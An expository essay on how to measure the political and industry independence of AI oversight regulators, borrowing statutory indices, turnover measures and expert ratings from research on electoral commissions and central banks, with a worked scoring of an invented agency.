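# Measuring independence and selective enforcement in technology regulators

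## What regulatory independence means, and why electoral commissions are a useful comparison

Regulatory independence is a supervisory body's freedom to apply its legal mandate without taking orders from the politicians who appoint and fund it, or from the companies it supervises. Economists first tried to measure it for central banks. Political scientists then applied the method to telecoms, energy and competition regulators, and others did similar work on the commissions that run elections. Measuring independence is now also a problem for AI oversight bodies, meaning any public or private body whose job is to test, license, audit or sanction AI developers.

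Suppose a technology regulator receives requests from two companies in the same month, each to release a new AI model. The two models score about the same on tests of dangerous capability. The first company's owners are close to the government, while the head of the second has criticised it in public. The regulator clears the first company's model in a week and holds the second's for three months.

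*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, imagines a similar case in which a president blocks one company's model but allows the model of a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. The example alludes to real events. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary federal review of the most capable models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from Anthropic, a company already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 Anthropic's rival OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and by July 8 it had the go-ahead for a broad release. It is hard to judge from outside whether the two companies' cases were alike.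 The Center concedes that the action over Anthropic's Mythos model, which had unusual hacking abilities, may have been legitimate. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases at all.

The imagined case could involve several different failures, which need separate names. **Political independence** is the degree to which a body takes its day-to-day decisions without interference from politicians or regard to their preferences. A director who never hears from the minister, but guesses what the minister would like and does it, is therefore not politically independent. **Industry independence** is the same freedom with respect to the companies the body oversees. **Selective enforcement** means treating like cases differently because of who the target is, whether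 by acting, not acting or choosing when to act. The three-month wait would be selective enforcement if nothing about the second model justified it. **Capture** is a lasting bias in a regulator's decisions toward the interest of a government, party or regulated company and away from its legal mandate. Because capture is lasting, a single pair of decisions cannot establish it.

Independence is also not the same as impartiality, as Joseph (2021) argues about elections in *Independence in Electoral Management*. Officials whom nobody can dismiss may still dislike the critic's company for their own reasons, so evidence of selective enforcement does not by itself show that someone ordered it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which covers outside evaluators of AI, treats financial conflicts of interest as manageable through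 disclosure and recusal, but political and ideological ones as harder to identify and contain.

### Two possible masters

A regulator can be independent of politicians but not of the companies it regulates, or the reverse. If the imagined regulator's director has a secure ten-year term, but its staff depend on the companies' own test results and hope to work for those companies later, it has political independence but little industry independence. If it instead has its own laboratory and a ban on industry employment, but the president can dismiss the director at will, it has industry independence but little political independence.

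Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, treat independence from politicians and independence from the industry as separate scales. They also make the stronger claim that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters", so one that is less independent of politicians should be more independent of the industry. This seems right when politicians and the industry disagree, but doubtful when they want the same thing. A politician with a stake in a regulated company can pass on that company's wishes through ordinary political control. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which rates national AI policies, combines "political or corporate influence" with the body's legal powers in one criterion. A single score would hide the difference between the two regulators just described.

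Independence from politicians may not be enough to give a regulator a good reputation. Gilardi and Maggetti report a study of newspaper coverage in 2006 and 2007 in which the Swiss Competition Commission, though independent of elected politicians, had less credibility than its British counterpart. They suggest that observers also need to see distance between a regulator and the industries it regulates. This comparison covers only two agencies, so it supports the idea but does not prove it.

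In both relationships, a body's legal independence can differ from how independently it operates. **Formal independence** is set out in the laws that establish and govern the body. **Independence in practice** is shown by how the body and those around it behave. Informal pressure, such as a phone call, can undermine strong legal protections, and some regulators with weak statutes behave quite independently.

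### What an electoral commission is

An electoral commission is the public body that runs or supervises elections. The research literature calls it an electoral management body. Depending on the country, it may register voters and parties, draw constituency boundaries, organise polling, announce the result or enforce campaign finance rules. Typically, a small group of commissioners sets policy and a much larger secretariat does the daily work.

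Some electoral commissions are regulators in the everyday sense. The UK's Electoral Commission oversees party and campaign finance. South Korea's National Election Commission can request financial documents from public and private institutions, summon party representatives for questioning and issue fines. People propose giving AI regulators roughly the same powers over developers.

Joseph, writing for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, sorts commissions into three models and gives their shares as of September 2021:

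- **Independent:** an institution legally separate from the executive manages elections. About 63.7 per cent of countries use this model.
- **Governmental:** a ministry or local authorities run elections as an ordinary public service. The share is 20.5 per cent.
- **Mixed:** usually an independent body sets policy or supervises while a ministry or local government does the practical work. The share is 13.5 per cent. In the Netherlands, for example, the Electoral Council registers parties and determines the final result, while the interior ministry and the municipalities organise the voting.

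The remaining 2.3 per cent hold no national elections. Countries rarely change model, and those that do nearly always adopt the independent one. Joseph counts 17 changes between 2006 and 2021, all in that direction. The last country to move from the independent model to the governmental one was the Czech Republic, in 1995.

The model is a poor guide to behaviour. Langford, Schiel and Wilson (2022), in *The Rise of Electoral Management Bodies*, found a correlation of only .08 between a country's model and experts' ratings of its commission's autonomy from government, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They had data on the model for relatively few observations, so the exact number deserves little weight. But a weak link makes sense. Governmental commissions are common in older, established democracies, where officials often run elections fairly without a separate institution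 to protect them, and 40 non-democracies reported an independent commission in 2019. Many commissions with "independent" in the title "are nothing of the sort", according to Cheeseman and Elklit (2020) in *Understanding and Assessing Electoral Commission Independence*.

Countries that want an impartial electoral commission have taken one of two opposite approaches. They either bar people with party ties and appoint judges, civil servants or other experts, or give seats to all the main parties so that they can watch one another. The second approach spread after 1989 in Central and Eastern Europe, where the secret police and their informers had left few citizens whom everyone trusted.

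### The case for the comparison

Joseph already draws part of the parallel by comparing supervisory commissions to financial market regulators and central banks. There are three further reasons to take the parallel seriously for AI oversight.

Politicians who appoint regulators have a stake in what those regulators decide. A government that appoints electoral commissioners will usually be on the ballot itself. With AI the stake is less direct but still large, because governments buy from AI companies and quarrel with them, and parties may want to use the products themselves. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that quietly lets the Republican National Committee have early access to a new model before an election but refuses it to the Democratic National Committee. No evidence suggests that this has happened, but the example shows how a decision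 about releasing a model could affect a political contest.

Both kinds of body also work under time pressure. If a commission has not ruled on a candidate's eligibility by polling day, its delay has in effect decided the question. AI companies launch within weeks of each other, so a slow review can do a developer much of the harm that a refusal would. According to *New AI Executive Order*, a briefing for developers by the law firm Jenner & Block, the June 2026 order provides for a voluntary 30-day window before release. That is a short time to test a powerful model, but a competitor could still launch first during the window.

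Independence also affects whether the losing side accepts a decision. Cheeseman and Elklit argue that when people do not see a commission as independent, they are likely to doubt the results it announces "even if they are accurate". Such doubts can have large consequences. In Malawi, the constitutional court overturned the 2019 election because the commission had not addressed complaints before announcing the result. The opposition won the new vote, and power changed hands peacefully. A developer that loses a ruling will not start mass protests, but it can sue or stop cooperating. Losing its cooperation is a serious problem under a voluntary system, because a company that thinks the regulator favored its rival has little reason to hand over its next model early.

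Langford and colleagues cite one dissenting argument that, in countries prone to electoral violence, a referee with a moderate lean toward the incumbent is more likely than a neutral one to deliver an outcome that both sides accept. They present it as an exception to most of the literature, and it concerns keeping the peace rather than judging fairly.

Electoral commissions also offer more data to study. Langford and colleagues could draw on 153 states from 1950 to 2019, while AI oversight bodies are few and have existed for only a few years.

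### Where it weakens

The biggest difference from electoral commissions is that AI regulators oversee very few companies. The Center for American Progress names three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as the clear leaders in advanced models, with a few others behind them. A regulator may therefore make only a handful of comparable decisions in a year, which leaves little to count. These companies also know far more about their models than any outsider does, which gives them a power over evaluators that political parties don't have over the people who count votes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that governments compel companies to share what evaluators need, and that evaluators be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

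This imbalance also undermines one of the two ways to achieve impartiality, which is to have rivals serve on the same body. Rival parties on an electoral commission can check each other because one side's gain is usually the other's loss. Rival AI companies on a regulator's board would still share an interest in light rules for themselves and high barriers for newcomers.

Secrecy is the next problem, because outsiders who cannot read the rules cannot tell whether two cases were alike. Election rules are public, and in a well-run election party agents and observers can watch the count. The American review relies on a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, which national security agencies are to build (Reddy, *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). There is a decent argument for keeping tests of hacking ability secret, but it is harder to extend to the whole framework.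 Officials finalised the framework in August 2026 and had still not released it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as still unpublished in mid-October. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources.) *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big companies had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from left and right wanted the text published.

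Finally, elections recur, and Cheeseman and Elklit recommend assessing a commission afresh at each one because its informal relations with the ruling party can change very quickly. Each election has a date, a result and a loser with a strong motive to look for faults. An AI regulator faces no similar test, and its mistakes are hard to detect, since a wrongly cleared model may do no visible harm for years and wrongly blocking one leaves almost no evidence of the error.

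For these reasons, the electoral research is most useful for studying control by politicians. Financial and competition regulators are a closer comparison when the concern is control by industry.

### Independence is a means

Independence protects a regulator's bad judgements as well as its good ones, so it should not be sought for its own sake. Gilardi and Maggetti give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which had more than 2,500 staff, wide powers and real independence from ministers. Critics still blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis of 2008, and the government decided to break it up.

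Independence can also conflict with accountability, since an independent regulator makes important decisions for which voters cannot directly punish it. Joseph proposes scrutiny by a permanent legislative committee on which no party has the advantage. Cheeseman and Elklit agree that duties to file accounts or appear before parliament need not undermine independence, but warn that politicians can use these duties to undermine it.

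British ministers gave this justification for a new power over the Electoral Commission in 2021. The Conservative government proposed to issue a policy statement to which the commission must "have regard", and said that this would make the commission more accountable to Parliament (Spotlight on Corruption, *Democracy in Danger*, 2025). That aim is respectable, but the government writes the statement, and the governing party competes in the elections that the commission regulates. New Zealand's justice minister can decide the content of the electoral commission's annual statement of intent, a power that looks at least as strong. Joseph thinks that using it to amend the commission's text would be controversial because of the country's tradition of a neutral public service, a restraint that can't be seen from the law alone.

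As a working distinction, accountability happens in public and usually after the decision, while interference tends to be private and aimed at a particular case. Many kinds of influence fall in between. The Center for American Progress wants courts to review any order restricting a model, which is easily compatible with independence. It would possibly add a congressional override, which is political control by another branch. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, worries that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. Giving that power to an independent body would not reduce it. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, in *Understanding election commissions as interdependent institutions*, would replace the ideal of independence with interdependence because commissions always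 operate among competing interests and unequal power. That describes the commissions' situation fairly, but it leaves open whose influence is legitimate and through what channels it should operate.

There are fairly few ways to influence a regulator. Politicians can appoint and dismiss its head, set its budget, or issue directions. Companies can hire away its staff, and they control access to the models and to the information needed to judge them. Governments can also restrict access by classifying the tests or the rules. Any of these kinds of influence may show up in whom the regulator targets and when it acts. In the example of the two imagined companies, clearing one in a week and making the other wait three months might both be lawful, but the difference would still decide which company reached the market first.

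## Scoring independence from the text of the law

The simplest way to measure a regulator's formal independence is to read the laws that govern it and mark them against a fixed list of questions. How long is the director's term? Who can dismiss the director, and for what reasons? Who controls the budget? Each answer gets a mark between 0 and 1, where 1 is the answer most favourable to independence, and the score is some average of the marks. Anyone with a copy of the statute can repeat the scoring. The method also works on a body that has not yet made any decisions, which makes it useful for new AI oversight bodies.

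### Two indices

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, built a central bank index that researchers still use. They read the central bank laws of 72 countries, going back to 1950 where possible, and coded 16 features in four groups:

- the chief executive's term, appointment, dismissal and other offices (20 per cent of the score)
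- who makes monetary policy, who wins a dispute between the bank and the government, and whether the bank has a role in the government's budget (15 per cent)
- the bank's legal objectives (15 per cent)
- limits on the bank's lending to the government (50 per cent)

They chose the weights they considered "most plausible", and found that equal weights gave very similar results. For the 1980s, West Germany's central bank had the highest score, 0.69, and Poland's had the lowest, 0.10.

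The item on objectives gives a bank full marks if price stability is its main or only goal and the bank has the final say when that goal conflicts with others. A bank that must also pursue a potentially conflicting goal, such as full employment, gets 0.40. Cukierman and colleagues acknowledge that this item does not reflect a bank's general independence from government. A similar item for AI would give a lower score to a body that must both regulate AI developers and promote the national AI industry. Such a conflict is worth recording, but separately, because a body with conflicting goals can still be independent.

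Gilardi's *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002) adapted the method to regulators in general. His index has 21 questions under five headings: the agency's head, its management board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. He averaged the scores under each heading and then averaged the five results. He wrote that combining them is "unavoidably arbitrary" and that equal weights were the simplest choice.

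Gilardi scored 33 regulators in seven Western European countries, using questionnaires that agency officials filled in. The Belgian and Italian electricity regulators scored highest, at 0.75. Germany's medicines institute scored 0.21, and sectors that the government regulated directly scored 0. Gilardi (2005) extended the data to 106 regulators in 17 countries.

### Scoring an invented agency

The provisions below are from the founding statute of the imagined regulator that cleared one company's AI model in a week and held back another's for three months. The marks follow Gilardi's scheme.

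| Question | Invented statute | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Director** | | **average 0.46** |
| Term of office | Five years | 0.60 |
| Who appoints? | One minister | 0.00 |
| Dismissal | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.67 |
| Other government posts | Not allowed | 1.00 |
| Reappointment | Once | 0.50 |
| Is independence a condition of appointment? | No | 0.00 |
| **Board** | | **average 0.16** |
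| Term of office | Four years | 0.40 |
| Who appoints? | The cabinet collectively | 0.25 |
| Dismissal | No rule | 0.33 |
| Other government posts | No rule | 0.00 |
| Reappointment | More than once | 0.00 |
| Is independence a condition of appointment? | No | 0.00 |
| **Government and parliament** | | **average 0.67** |
| Does the statute declare the agency independent? | Yes | 1.00 |
| Duties to the government | Annual report, for information only | 0.67 |
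| Duties to parliament | Annual report, for information only | 0.67 |
| Who, besides a court, can overturn its decisions? | The government, under certain conditions | 0.33 |
| **Finances and organisation** | | **average 0.50** |
| Source of budget | The government and company fees | 0.50 |
| Control of budget | The government | 0.00 |
| Internal organisation | The agency decides | 1.00 |
| Staff policy | The agency and the government decide jointly | 0.50 |
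| **Powers** | | **average 1.00** |
| Who regulates the sector? | The agency alone | 1.00 |

The scores for the five headings average 0.56. Britain's Financial Services Authority had the same score in Gilardi's data, but the two bodies need not have much in common, since many combinations of marks give the same average.

The total depends heavily on the weights. If every question counts equally, instead of every heading, the same statute gets 0.45. If the director and the board count for 35 per cent each and the other three headings for 10 per cent each, it gets 0.44. A minister defending the bill could quote 0.56 and a critic 0.44 without disagreeing about a word of the statute. (It would be wrong to compare the 0.44 with Gilardi's published scores, because new weights would change the other regulators' scores too.)

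Weighting the headings equally also gives the questions very unequal weights. The only question about powers accounts for a fifth of the score, while each question about the director accounts for a thirtieth. Suppose parliament amends the bill so that the minister can dismiss the director at will. The director loses removal protection, a rule that limits dismissal to stated causes such as misconduct, but the score falls only from 0.56 to 0.54. If parliament instead makes the agency share its regulatory powers with the government, the score falls to 0.41. The second change seems unlikely to do nearly seven times as much damage to the agency's independence as the first.

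Another problem with averages is that strong provisions make up for weak ones. An agency with full marks on 20 questions would score 0.97 even if the minister could dismiss its head at will, though the threat of dismissal might give the minister all the influence needed.

The choice of questions also affects the score. The invented agency's director would average 0.58 on the central bank index's four questions about the chief executive and 0.46 on Gilardi's six. Most of the gap comes from Gilardi's two extra questions, on reappointment and on independence as a condition of appointment.

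These choices matter less in a study of many regulators. Gilardi repeated his statistical analysis with different weights and would have interpreted the results the same way. But someone scoring an AI oversight body usually cares about that particular body, and a swing of 0.12 is large for a single body.

### Hanretty and Koop's objections

Hanretty and Koop (2012) argue in *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies* that arbitrary weights are one of several problems with indices of formal independence.

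Their first objection is that the score counts powers as independence. The invented agency gets a fifth of the possible score for being the only regulator in its sector. But an agency can have wide powers and use them exactly as the minister wishes, or have narrow powers and use them freely. Mixing the two also means that if regulators with high scores do a better job, later researchers can't tell whether independence or powers made the difference.

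Gilardi had argued that critics should judge his index only against the concept he set out to measure, independence as written in statutes. This is a fair answer to the complaint that law differs from practice, but not to the objection about powers, because powers and independence are different things even in a statute.

Gaps in the law are also hard to score. The invented statute has no rule on dismissing board members, for which Gilardi's scheme gives 0.33. In the central bank index, a law with no provision for dismissing the chief executive gets 1.00, the highest possible mark. Applying that mark to the invented board would raise the agency's total to 0.58. Hanretty and Koop point out that legislators sometimes leave out a rule because they can't imagine anyone needing it. For example, in a country where no minister would consider sitting on a regulator's board, legislators may not bother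 to forbid it.

The ranking of the answers can be doubtful too. Gilardi's scheme gives 0.50 for appointment by the legislature and 0.25 for appointment by the cabinet, but the two may be much the same if the cabinet has a majority in the legislature. Where each faction in parliament fills some of the seats, the board may become extremely partisan.

Even when an index ranks legal provisions in the right order, the gaps between their scores may be wrong. Gilardi gives 1 for a ban on reappointment, 0.5 for one reappointment and 0 for more than one, which treats the two steps as equal. The step from a ban to one reappointment probably matters more, because a director who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the minister, while one who has already served two terms may be ready to retire.

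### Estimating the weights from data

Hanretty and Koop's alternative is item response theory, a method from educational testing. An examiner who only counts correct answers treats every question as equally informative. By comparing many students' answers, the examiner can find out which questions are harder, and which are useless because strong students get them right no more often than weak ones. The examiner can then estimate each student's ability from the whole pattern of answers, giving useless questions little weight. Hanretty and Koop apply the same method to regulators, estimating formal independence instead of ability.

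For regulator *i* and question *j*, their model is:

yᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here θ is the regulator's formal independence, which nobody can observe directly. The weight β is how closely the question tracks that independence, α is a baseline for the question, and ε is random error. The result, y, is a hidden score, which a series of cut-offs turns into one of the possible answers. On the question about term length, for example, a regulator whose y passes one cut-off has a five-year term instead of a four-year one, and a regulator that passes the next has a six-year term. The researchers estimate the cut-offs from the data, so the step from five years to six can be larger than the step from four to five. A β close to zero means the question has little or nothing to do with formal independence, while a negative β means the answers meant to indicate more independence actually go with less.

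Hanretty and Koop identified 502 organisations from the membership lists of international associations in seven sectors: competition, financial markets, telecoms, energy, pharmaceuticals, food safety and the environment. They sent these organisations an online survey based on Gilardi's questions and obtained data on 175 agencies. To discourage flattering answers, they never used the word "independence" in the survey. They recorded "no specific provision" separately. They also checked the answers of 20 European competition authorities against the statutes. Agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

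Agencies in richer countries were more likely to respond, so Hanretty and Koop warn that the results may not hold for developing countries.

Four questions did not track the underlying trait. Whether the agency had exclusive powers in its sector was almost unrelated to it, as their first objection would predict. Agencies tended to have more formal independence when they had heavier duties to report to the legislature, and when the executive appointed their head or board members, although Gilardi gives lower marks for each of these. Perhaps legislators want more reports from bodies they cannot otherwise control, though the survey does not test this.

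Hanretty and Koop dropped these four questions and estimated the model again. Leaving the same four out of the invented agency's score, and averaging what remains under the other four headings, gives 0.47. (This is still a simple average. Their own method would also estimate new weights and spacing.)

Among the questions that did track independence, the best single indicator was the length of board members' terms. Questions about the head and the board deserved more weight than Gilardi gave them, and questions about running the organisation deserved less. Terms of more than six years for the head and full agency control over internal organisation appeared mainly in the statutes of the most independent agencies. Politicians reluctant to give up control made other concessions more easily, such as moving control of the budget to an audit office or limiting reappointments.

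The results on gaps in the law were mixed. Agencies whose statutes had no rule on term lengths, or on whether the head could hold another public post, tended to have low formal independence. But an agency with no rule on dismissal or on board members' other posts could be more independent than one with an explicit but weak rule. The invented statute has no rule on dismissal or other posts for its board. Treating these two rules as missing data, as Hanretty and Koop suggest, leaves the board's average at 0.16 because its other marks are just as low.

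Gilardi and Maggetti describe an early version of the new measure as "quite strongly correlated" with Gilardi's index, but the new measure changed one of his findings. Gilardi had found that formal independence rose with the risk that a government would lose power, but fell again where that risk was very high. When Hanretty and Koop ran the same raw data through their model, the fall disappeared.

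Hanretty and Koop conclude that researchers should drop the method of appointment from indices of independence. This seems too strong if the aim is to judge how well a law protects a regulator. A legislature can grant some legal protections and withhold others, whereas exam answers all reflect one ability. The model identifies the provisions that tend to appear together in statutes. If ministers insist on choosing the director whatever else they concede, the method of appointment will not vary with the other provisions, but it will still give ministers a way to influence the agency. Hanretty and Koop acknowledge that appointment may be related to independence in practice.

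Formal independence may also be more than one trait. *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin 2013) coded 50 structural features of 321 American federal agencies and used a similar model to estimate two traits, which are how far the law limits politicians' choice of an agency's leaders and how far it limits their power to review the agency's policies. An agency can score high on the first and low on the second, for example if its leaders have secure terms but must send their rules to the White House for review before issuing them.

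Selin's data also show why coding statutory provisions is better than trusting an agency's label. Scholars usually class the Federal Communications Commission as an independent commission, but its statute gave its members no protection from removal, while six bodies inside ordinary government departments had that protection.

### Keeping up with amendments

A score describes the law on a particular date. Selin notes that most researchers had coded the statute that founded each agency, although Congress routinely amends these statutes. Congress had amended the Department of Energy's founding statute more than 40 times since 1977. Selin therefore coded the law as it stood in 2013.

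Coding the current law solves the problem only briefly and gives no history. Cukierman and colleagues gave each country one code per decade, based on the law in force for at least half of that decade. A government could have removed a central bank's protections for three years and then restored them without the change appearing in the data.

*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga 2025) codes the same features year by year for 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. Garriga worked through more than 2,400 documents, often comparing successive versions of a law. Of the over 1,100 laws found to have reformed central banks, 441 changed their independence as the index measures it, and it takes a close reading to identify those.

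Central banks have generally become more independent. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) finds this trend in an index that covers 155 countries over the century to 2023. *Central bank independence*, by Eijffinger and de Haan, cites Romelli's count that reforms after 2016 raised independence in 35 cases and lowered it in only 7. Garriga emphasizes the reversals more, and finds many reforms in the past two decades that reduced independence. The countries that only Garriga's dataset covers tend to have less independent central banks, so earlier studies may have overestimated the world average. Scores for AI oversight bodies could have the same bias if researchers start with the countries whose laws are easiest to find.

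Even a careful yearly coding will miss some amendments because the index has no question about them. For example, none of Gilardi's 21 questions is about ministerial guidance, so the British government's policy statement for the Electoral Commission could leave the score unchanged.

Provisions that are no longer valid can also mislead coders. The US Supreme Court ruled certain legislative vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha*. These vetoes let Congress block an agency's decision without passing a new law. Selin reports that hundreds of veto provisions remain in the US Code, and that agencies generally still comply with them to avoid conflict with congressional committees.

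### What a legal score is good for

A legal score is most useful while legislators are still drafting the law. At this stage, the marks for individual questions help more than the total because they show where a bill is weak. The invented agency scores lowest on its board. Parliament could give board members the same removal protection as the director, ban them from other government posts and allow only one reappointment. These three amendments would raise the board's average from 0.16 to 0.47 and the agency's total from 0.56 to 0.62.

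The same marks are useful for comparing similar bodies and for following one body over time. If a government says a reform strengthens its AI regulator, anyone can code the old and new versions of the law and see which provisions changed. Because the weights are open to dispute, it is best to publish the individual marks with the total and to show the total under more than one set of weights. Cukierman and colleagues also see a legal score as a record of how much independence legislators meant to grant, which is worth knowing even if the body's actual independence differs.

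Gilardi's list needs some additions before anyone uses it on AI oversight bodies. It has no question about what kind of legal act created the body. Selin considers this important because agencies created by executive order or departmental decision are less durable and more subject to presidential influence than those created by statute. The current American review of AI models rests on an executive order.

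The index measures formal independence only from politicians. An agency that gets all its money from outside the government gets the top score on that question, even if the money comes from fees paid by the companies it regulates. Independence from industry therefore needs separate questions and a separate score.

A high legal score is weak evidence that a regulator will behave independently. Hanretty and Koop compared their measure with ratings of 16 European regulators' independence in practice and found a correlation of 0.34, against 0.23 for the older index. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Laws cannot cover every situation, and people do not always follow them. Argentina's central bank scored 0.40 for the 1980s, above the median, and its governor had a legal term of four years, but governors lasted about one year on average between 1950 and 1989.

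## Measuring independence in practice

The gap between the legal and actual terms of Argentina's central bank governors is easy to check because the dates when they take and leave office are public. Most influence on a regulator, like a minister's phone calls, is harder to observe. Researchers therefore look for signs of it, such as agency heads losing their jobs when governments change, low ratings from experts who follow the regulator closely, or staff reporting pressure in surveys.

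### Who keeps the job

Two measures from research on central banks require little more than dates. The **turnover rate** is one divided by the average tenure, in years, of a body's chief executives. **Political vulnerability** is the share of changes in government that are followed within six months by a new chief executive at the body.

Suppose the imagined AI regulator has existed for 20 years and has had five heads. Their average tenure is four years, so the turnover rate is 0.25. The government changed six times in those years, and a new head took over within six months after three of those changes, so political vulnerability is 50 per cent.

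Chance alone would rarely produce that 50 per cent. Five heads means four handovers. The six-month periods after the six changes of government add up to three years out of 20, so if handovers fell at random, fewer than one of the four would land in those periods on average. Three or more would do so only about 1 per cent of the time. But the same pattern could appear without any minister forcing anyone out if the law starts each head's term shortly after an election.

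Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free*, would still count such a case as political vulnerability, reasoning that a head who arrives with a government is in some sense that government's choice. This is reasonable, but it means the measure partly reflects how the law sets terms of office. They also count any election as a change of government, even if the same parties stay in power.

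The data cover 321 heads of 87 regulators in 17 West European countries, with dates taken mostly from press releases and newspapers. The average turnover rate was 0.19, or a tenure of a little over five years, and average political vulnerability was 9 per cent. The score for independence in practice is one minus the mean of these two measures, each expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. An average regulator therefore scores 1. The imagined AI regulator is 0.5 standard deviations above average on turnover and 2.9 above on vulnerability, so it scores about −0.7. The real regulators ranged from −2.03 to 1.88.

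A high turnover rate could simply mean that regulators retire early or get good offers elsewhere. Hanretty and Koop have two decent answers. Turnover at the regulators had almost no correlation with turnover among company chief executives in the same countries (−0.08), so national habits about changing jobs do not explain it. Regulator turnover did correlate at 0.67 with the share of heads who left before serving two-thirds of their term, a measure from Maggetti (2007).

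Low turnover is harder to interpret. A minister has no reason to replace a head who does whatever the minister wants, so an obedient regulator can have the same turnover rate as an independent one. Hanretty and Koop have to assume that long tenure means independence. To defend this assumption, they point out that only 26 heads served for 12 years or more, and that 18 of those led agencies with a political vulnerability of zero. This is weak evidence, because a head who adapts to each new government would also survive every change.

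The biographies are more convincing. Gordon Borrie ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for 16 years, mostly under Conservative governments, and later entered the House of Lords as a Labour peer. Valfrid Paulsson, the first head of Sweden's environmental regulator, successfully opposed a Social Democratic government's plan to dam a river and went on to serve under two conservative governments. But checking biographies means looking at what the heads did in office, which the dates were supposed to make unnecessary.

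Political vulnerability scores also leave out relevant facts. The Greek financial markets regulator scored 20 per cent because it got a new head after only one of five changes of government. That time, in 2004, the new government replaced the entire board, and prosecutors later charged the previous head with negligence. In Britain, Labour returned to power in 1997 and declined to reappoint several regulators when their terms ran out about three years later, well after the six-month limit. One of them was the head of Borrie's old agency, the Office of Fair Trading. Some people thought he was not up to the job, while others told the *Financial Times* that he had refused politically inspired demands for inquiries. The date of his departure does not show which account is true.

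Governments seldom dismiss a regulator openly. Hanretty and Koop found few clear dismissals, a fair number of resignations under pressure, and many more cases where the government let a term expire. Anyone tracking an AI oversight body should therefore record when and how each head left and the reasons each side gave.

A young regulator has little history to measure. After one change of government, its political vulnerability can only be 0 or 100 per cent. Neither measure covers independence from industry, since a regulator's head may last 15 years because the companies are happy.

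### Asking experts

Experts can judge a body in its first year and consider things that leave no dated record. The best-known ratings of electoral commissions come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), an academic project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden.

V-Dem asks whether the election commission has enough autonomy from the government to apply election law impartially in national elections. According to Kerr and Lührmann's *Public Trust in Elections* (2016), the scale runs from 0, where the government, the military or another de facto ruler controls the commission, to 4, where the commission is autonomous and applies the rules impartially. Because the question combines independence and impartiality, the scale has no obvious score for a commission that nobody controls but whose members favour one party.

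According to *Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question and country, and at least three of the five should be citizens or permanent residents. It disqualifies candidates with close ties to a party, to senior officials or to a politically affiliated think tank. V-Dem keeps the experts' names secret, partly to protect those in repressive countries and partly because governments have an interest in influencing the ratings.

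V-Dem combines the experts' answers using a version of item response theory rather than averaging them. Hanretty and Koop used the same method for statutes, but here experts take the place of questions. If two experts both give a commission a 2, but one of them usually marks lower than colleagues who rate the same cases, the model treats the stricter expert's 2 as a sign of somewhat more autonomy. It also gives less weight to experts whose answers fit poorly with everyone else's, and accounts for how confident each expert claims to be. The result is an estimate with a margin of uncertainty, which is important to consider when the estimate is based on only about five experts.

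A statistical model can correct for experts who are strict or careless, but not for an error they all share. Few experts have seen a minister put pressure on an electoral commissioner, so they may judge a commission's autonomy by how clean the election was, which many of them have seen for themselves. To the extent that they do, a correlation between autonomy and election quality is evidence of how experts reason, and only weak evidence of what commissions do.

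Correlating V-Dem's commission autonomy rating with its clean elections index makes this worse, because the rating is one of the index's eight components and is therefore partly being correlated with itself. Another component is a general rating of whether the election was free and fair. V-Dem's *Structure of Aggregation v16* keeps both components in the 2026 release.

Birch and Van Ham (2017), in *Getting away with foul play*, avoid this arithmetical overlap by building their own measure of election quality from the ratings for vote buying, intimidation, violence and other irregularities such as ballot-stuffing. However, V-Dem groups its questions into surveys by theme, so the people who rate a country's commission will often also rate its vote buying. Their general impression of an election can still influence both ratings.

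Another weakness is that nobody can check the reasoning behind the scores. V-Dem's experts don't record the facts they base their scores on, according to Maerz and Weidmann's *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*. The paper outlines a pilot, using the 2026 data, in which a language model drafts background information with references for each country and year, and the experts verify it. Critics could then use the references to dispute a particular score. But five experts who have all read the same summary may agree only because of it, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the score is right.

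Expert ratings of AI oversight bodies would have the same problem with inference, since someone who thinks a regulator was wrong to block a model may conclude that it was pressured. Asking about particular events before asking for an overall rating would help. For example, a survey could ask whether the regulator ever reversed a staff recommendation after a meeting with a minister or a company. Finding suitable experts could be harder still. The equivalent of V-Dem's rule on party ties would be a rule on ties to AI companies, and many of the people who know the most about testing advanced models work or have worked for those companies.

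### Surveys and checklists

Another way to measure a regulator's independence is to survey its staff. Garnett and James argue that surveys of electoral officials should supplement expert ratings, because officials have practical knowledge that outsiders lack. But officials also have a motive to describe their own institution as independent, or to exaggerate its problems if they have fallen out with its leadership. Questions about specific incidents in the past year are probably more reliable than questions about independence in general, and staff need to be sure that their answers are anonymous.

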